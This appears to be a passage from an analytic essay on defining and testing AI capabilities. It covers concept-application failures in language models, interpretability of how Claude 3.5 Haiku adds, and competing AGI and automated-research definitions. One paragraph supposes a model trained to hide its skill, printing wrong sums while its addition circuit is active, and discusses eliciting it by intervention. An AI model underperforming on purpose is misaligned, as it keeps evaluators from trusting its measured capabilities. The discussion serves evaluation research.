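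They show that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. It is enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, since keystones would still detect models that made only some of the human mistakes. Testing on a random sample does not require this assumption. If a model gets 95 percent of 200 random two-digit sums right, it will probably do about as well on the other two-digit sums, however strange its mistakes are. The difficulty arises when evaluators draw conclusions about tasks unlike the ones in the test.

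The argument is related to Quine's remark about kinds. When a pupil defines a haiku well, the teacher expects the pupil to recognise haikus, because earlier pupils who gave good definitions could do so and this pupil is of the same kind. Evaluators know much less about which models are alike in this respect, or whether any of them are like people.

### Testing for potemkins

A single counterexample shows that a keystone doesn't guarantee understanding, but evaluators can still use a test that rarely misleads them, so it matters how often a keystone does. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, from 2024 and early 2025, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly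 by saying whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the actual error rate. A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. Results also varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing to generate a proper example in 23 percent of cases and Qwen2-VL in 62 percent.

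The failures are real, but they support the theory only if people who can define these concepts would not fail in the same way. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues discuss this problem, using the quadratic formula as their example, and they tried larger keystones in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly. This helped only a little. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, which a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each question right would do about 35 percent of the time. Their evidence that people would have found the tasks easy is a set of printed examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. A control group of people who had given correct definitions would have been better evidence.

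A second experiment tested whether models misunderstand concepts consistently, like a person who has the wrong rule for haikus, or have no stable interpretation. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random guessing, scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. This means GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and o3-mini hardly ever did. Even a consistent model could use concepts incorrectly, as DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 but made mistakes in about half of the editing tasks.

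The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them and mark their own answers. The marking was wrong or inconsistent about 31 percent of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when an answer and its mark conflict, at least one of them is wrong. In one example, a model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. But a single mistake doesn't establish misunderstanding. People who can add sometimes slip, and this standard would count every slip as a failure to understand addition.

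None of these experiments looked inside a model. They found differences between tasks that exam questions had hidden, which is a reason to use more varied tests and not yet a reason to put a mechanism into the definition. (All the models are now old, so the rates say little about current ones. The argument about keystones does not depend on the rates.)

### How language models add

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of "features", components that each tend to become active for one recognisable thing. They then followed how the features affected one another.

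"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, and its features work like a small table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95. The estimate can be rough because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95.

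When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens). It had presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from the skill. That would also help to explain the gap between definitions and use that Mancoridis and colleagues found. A good explanation of carrying is strong evidence that a person can carry, but the researchers did not find the procedure that this model described.

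Other studies describe the process differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three other models and found that they arrange numbers along a helix and add them much like turning the hands of a clock. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found many neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range. Models may differ in how they add, or the researchers may be describing similar processes at different levels of detail.

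### Does the mechanism settle the question?

Hardly anyone uses "can add" to mean only adding by carrying. If it meant that, Claude 3.5 Haiku would be unable to add 36 and 59 however often it answered 95, and so would a shopkeeper who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1. The findings also make the contrast between calculating and looking things up less sharp than the critic assumed. Like people who learned their one-digit sums by heart, the model uses a small table as one step of a procedure that covers many more sums than the table contains.

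So the mechanism doesn't settle whether the model can add two-digit numbers. The model would meet the definition with the 95 percent mark if it got 99 percent of the 8,100 sums right by a clumsy method, and would fail it if it got only 60 percent right by an elegant one.

The mechanism is still useful evidence about sums that nobody has tried. If the estimate is sometimes too far off, some of the model's answers should be wrong by ten or twenty but have the right last digit. An evaluator can check this by collecting the wrong answers. If the model were guessing, only about one in ten of them would have the right last digit.

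Reference to internal structure can also help when behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found the same last-digit features active in texts without a plus sign. One was a reference to a journal article, where the model could work out the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year just before the first volume. It would be hard to tell from the output alone whether the model had calculated the year or remembered it, but the active features are evidence that it calculated it.

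Somebody who accepts Borsboom's causal account will give these results more weight, because researchers seem to have found a real attribute that causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks the results only partially support realism about capabilities until researchers find equally robust links for complex capabilities such as reasoning. Until then, researchers can't define "can reason" by its mechanism, because they don't know what the mechanism is.

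### Naming a circuit

Even to find an addition circuit, researchers had to know they were looking for addition. Anthropic's researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and checked which answers it made more likely. One feature was active on the 200 sums in which one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers described what they found as addition because the inputs were sums and the outputs were mostly right. Someone who saw only the network's weights, without knowing what the inputs and outputs meant, would have had no reason to call any part of it an "addition circuit".

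Internal evidence about an ability depends on a behavioural criterion, but this need not make the reasoning circular. Researchers can define addition by behaviour, without mentioning circuits, use that definition to find a circuit, and then make predictions about the circuit that may turn out false. The reasoning would be circular if they defined the addition circuit as whatever is active when the model adds, and then said that the model adds whenever the circuit is active, because nothing could count against either claim.

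The predictions have to concern new cases, for the same reason that evaluators must check a new test on models they did not use to choose its items. A large model may have ten million features. If each were active on a random half of all sums, then in a set of 20 sums, about ten features would by luck be active on exactly the ones the model got right. Interventions are a harder test, because the researcher changes the feature and sees whether the answer changes as the researcher predicted from the label. Anthropic's researchers checked some of their labels this way.

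Once a circuit has been labelled, internal and behavioural evidence can correct each other, much as successive thermometers did. Suppose a model gets some sums right while its supposed addition circuit stays inactive. The evaluator may suspect that the model has memorised the answers and test it on new sums. If the model fails, the original score was misleading, but if it succeeds, it has another way of adding and the circuit's label was too narrow.

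The reverse case matters more for safety. Suppose the addition circuit is active and seems to produce the right sum, but the model prints a wrong one, perhaps because training taught it to hide the skill. The researcher could switch off whatever seems to be interfering and see whether correct answers appear. If they do, the model could add all along, in the sense evaluators mean when they talk about eliciting a capability. If intervention after intervention fails to produce a correct answer, the researcher has less and less reason to call it an addition circuit.

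One weakness of this procedure is that the tests and labels can share a flaw, for instance if both come from sums in a single format. Another is that the tools miss a great deal. Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Failing to find an addition circuit is therefore weak evidence that a model can't add, as is failing to find a prompt that gets it to add correctly.

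The correction also needs a starting point that is roughly right. Thermometry began with judgements of hot and cold on which people mostly agreed, and research on addition begins with sums that anybody can check. People agree less about which outputs would show that a model "can do research". If two teams used different tests to pick out a "research circuit", they might well identify different parts of the same model, and they could not determine which test was better by examining the model's internals further.

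## Definitions of AGI and automated research in use

People find it even harder to agree on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) than on what counts as being able to do research, but forecasters and companies use both terms. Anyone who predicts a date for AGI or announces an automated researcher relies on some definition, and the same statement could be false under a different one. We can compare the definitions now in use by asking four questions about each: what procedure decides whether a system qualifies, who judges the result, which important term is left undefined, and what would count against a claim that a system qualifies.

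### Ten equal parts

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. A standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew names 16 broad abilities in the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors left out the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They arranged the rest into ten components, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

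A claim that a model is AGI in this sense can be false, because the model must at least match the adult on every component. A high total score is not enough, since a model could score 90 percent and still be unable to store any long-term memories.

The total also depends on how the researchers divided the abilities. McGrew lists two kinds of knowledge, general and specialised, and one ability for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues have one component for knowledge and two for memory, storage and retrieval. GPT-5 got 9 of the 10 points for knowledge, 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval. If they had kept McGrew's division, and GPT-5 had got 9 points for each kind of knowledge and 2 for memory (the average of its storage and retrieval scores), it would have scored 64 percent instead of 57. They chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, which is reasonable, but a different division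 with equal weights would have been equally broad.

The term "well-educated adult" is fairly precise, because psychologists know how such people perform on psychological tests. It is less clear what counts as the AI. If a model saves notes to a file and reads them a week later, an evaluator has to decide whether the file is part of the model before judging whether the model can store memories.

### Two forecasting standards

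Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has two questions about AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize and score at least 90 percent on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The system must be "unified" rather than a bundle of four separate programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what is happening in the game.

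The other question, about the first "general AI system", is more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. It must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car, score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large exam and 90 percent on average, and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

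In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses another standard. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought such agreement 80 percent likely, which implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a later median date without the assumption.

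Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 reflects disagreement about progress, because different people answered. But Metaculus's forecasters had the same evidence about AI for both of their questions, and their answers still differed by four years. The standards also differ in which abilities they require, not only in how strict they are. A system could meet the institute's standard without being able to direct a robot, and another could assemble the car and pass the exams but do worse than a 90th-percentile tax lawyer.

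*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a larger gap within a single survey of experts. Their median date was 2047 for machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would remain to automate for another 69 years. Perhaps some respondents thought that full automation required employers to replace their workers. Either way, much of the gap must come from how respondents understood the two phrases rather than from what they expected AI to achieve.

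### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge whether a definition of AGI is suitable for public decisions, such as when a regulation takes effect. It has five criteria, each marked high, partial or low:

- Test: could independent people reproduce the verdict?
- Breadth: does the definition require success in very different areas, which nobody can select after seeing the results?
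- Autonomy: does it specify whether the system must act on its own?
- Comparison: does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- Stability: do old results remain comparable when somebody revises the rule?

There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the resulting judgments, who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who may change the rule.

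| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matches a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
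| Learns new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Rejects any single threshold | low | – | – | – | – |

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds only under the first definition, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The fourth definition uses the same adult as its standard, but the claim fails because the system has to match that adult in every component. So people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether current systems are AGI.

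One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same marks. The "high" given to the test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues should be a "partial" under the paper's scoring rules, which require "partial" if a definition has a procedure but leaves open a boundary, a data requirement or a way of combining scores that could affect the verdict. Aguilera Briones's discussion of this definition lists several such choices, including how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the components, and concludes that they "remain discretionary at decision-relevant points".

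"Partial" is the better mark for how definite the definition is, because it fixes the weights but not how the tests may be adapted. Hendrycks and colleagues published the weights, so they are definite today even if they change later, and the definition already loses marks for possible changes under stability. But one team might let a model use saved notes in a memory test while another forbids them, and the same model could then pass one version and fail the other. Even so, the claim about current systems fails under the version in which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

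The "high" rating for ARC-AGI is doubtful for a different reason. The benchmark has fixed tasks and scoring, but ARC Prize has said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so independent evaluators could reproduce a score without establishing whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones also relies on outdated evidence, a best competition score of 24 percent in 2025 on an earlier version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since been far higher with either harness.

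The audit is useful because a definition can determine who gets paid. Aguilera Briones describes the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights were to last until AGI. Public reporting indicates that, from 2019, OpenAI alone would make the initial decision that AGI had arrived, although it had an interest in the outcome. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026, without explaining why, they changed the terms again so that much less depended on whether AGI had arrived, and the remaining payments were no longer tied to technological milestones.

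### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI measured success with an agentic classifier, an AI system that examined coding agents' work and judged whether they had done what the researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so tasks of several days presumably needed even more.

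This doesn't refute the claim, because the definition allows human direction, which a human intern would also get. But the definition doesn't limit how much. If a three-day task involves 30 decisions, an agent that needs one corrected and an agent that needs 20 corrected could both succeed "under human direction", although the researcher did most of the thinking in the second case.

The definition doesn't specify a success rate either, and the published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeeded at 45 of 100 tasks and clearly failed at 15, the reported rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. The reported rate could be too high or too low, because the uncertain cases might be failures that nobody noticed or good ideas that will take months to test.

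OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much research the agents can do. OpenAI warns that simple measures of activity are hard to interpret. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output, and people continued to set the research priorities.

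It would be easier to tell whether the claim had failed if the company had named a set of tasks and a minimum success rate in advance. Complete failure on multi-day tasks would count against the claim, but it is unclear whether a 20 percent success rate would.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development in which its Claude models play various roles. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at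 AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 percent in March.)

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

AL4 has its own description, and a person can check a task against it, so the index's definition of "Claude leads this task" is not circular. If an auditor found that a researcher had redesigned an experiment halfway through and done most of the analysis, the AL4 rating would be false even if every Claude model agreed with it. The definition would be circular if it meant only that a Claude model had given the task that rating, because then nobody could find a rating wrong. The ratings may still be biased, and the measurement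 is circular because anyone who relies on them has to assume that Claude can judge research, which is part of doing research.

A small bias in the rating model can greatly change the index. Suppose the model correctly identifies 95 percent of the tasks that Claude leads but also rates 15 percent of the others as led by Claude. If Claude leads 14 percent of the tasks, the index will show 26 percent. However, the February figure makes a constant error of this size implausible, because the index would have shown at least 15 percent then even if Claude had led no tasks. If bias accounts for much of the August figure, it must have grown since February, perhaps because Anthropic changed the rating model or because more tasks now fall near the boundary between AL3 and AL4.

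The result also depends on what counts as a unit of work. Suppose people lead 100 tasks a week, and Claude then takes on 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. If the index counts tasks equally, Claude leads 35 of 135, or 26 percent, though people still lead 100. This affects forecasts such as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Claude's share could rise from 26 percent to 90 percent through added small tasks, without Claude taking over any of the work that limits progress.

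Epoch AI wrote the list of research activities that OpenAI used to classify its agents' work. Epoch AI cautions that people need more than such a list to monitor and forecast automation.

Outsiders can't check the ratings without access to Anthropic's records. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company assessment of automated research, from February, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR judged the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Using work records avoids asking people to estimate how much AI helps them, but it makes the choice of rater more important.

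In November, METR published its own investigation, based on staff interviews and internal data. Mowshowitz reproduces its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting people rather than working on its own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

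These findings fit an index with much work at AL3 and AL4 and none at AL5. They don't confirm the 26 percent figure, because progress could double whether Claude led a tenth of the work or half of it. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from the public version, which McCandlish accepts makes METR's work harder to check. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration of its research, which suggests that Anthropic did not exaggerate it in that report.

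### Comparing the answers

| Definition | Operation that decides | Judge | Term left open | What would count against a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten abilities | The researchers who wrote it | What belongs to "an AI" | Falling short of the adult on one component |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Metaculus | "Unified" system | Failing any one test |
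| Metaculus, general | Conversation, robot, exam and programming tests | Metaculus | A "well-designed" Turing test | Failing any one test |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Comparison with professionals | Most of the expert panel | "Mainly non-physical" occupation | One such occupation where the professional does better |
| OpenAI's research intern | Success on researchers' tasks | OpenAI's classifier | "Under human direction" | Complete failure on tasks of a few days, since there is no minimum rate |
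| Anthropic's "leads" | Rating of work records | Anthropic's models | "Most of a task" | An audit finding that people did most of the work |

None of these definitions is strictly circular. The two company definitions are the hardest for outsiders to refute, because the company holds the evidence and uses its own AI system to judge it.

OpenAI could make its definition much more precise. For example, outside researchers could choose 100 tasks in advance, each of which would take a skilled person two to four days. The system would qualify if it completed at least 80 with no more than one intervention per task, according to judges who didn't know whether a person or a machine had done the work. Other companies could take the same test, and people could compare systems from one year to the next. Nobody could excuse a failure by changing the tasks afterwards.

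But such a test would leave out much of research. Outsiders can choose and mark 100 tasks only if somebody already knows roughly what success would look like. Researchers often have to decide which problem is worth solving and whether a surprising result means anything. A fixed test can also make one minor requirement decisive. If a system did everything on Metaculus's first list except explore all the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question would stay open, and forecasts of "weakly general AI" would depend on when a system could finish that task.

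How strict a definition should be also depends on its use. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition can reasonably tolerate false alarms if it is meant to trigger precautions, but not if it settles a public claim that a capability has arrived. A company could therefore follow Carnap and publish two conditions, one that would establish its claim and one that would refute it. For the research intern, 80 successes with at most one intervention each might establish the claim, and fewer than 20 successes with any amount of help might refute it. If a system completed 60 tasks, most of them with several corrections, the claim would remain undetermined.
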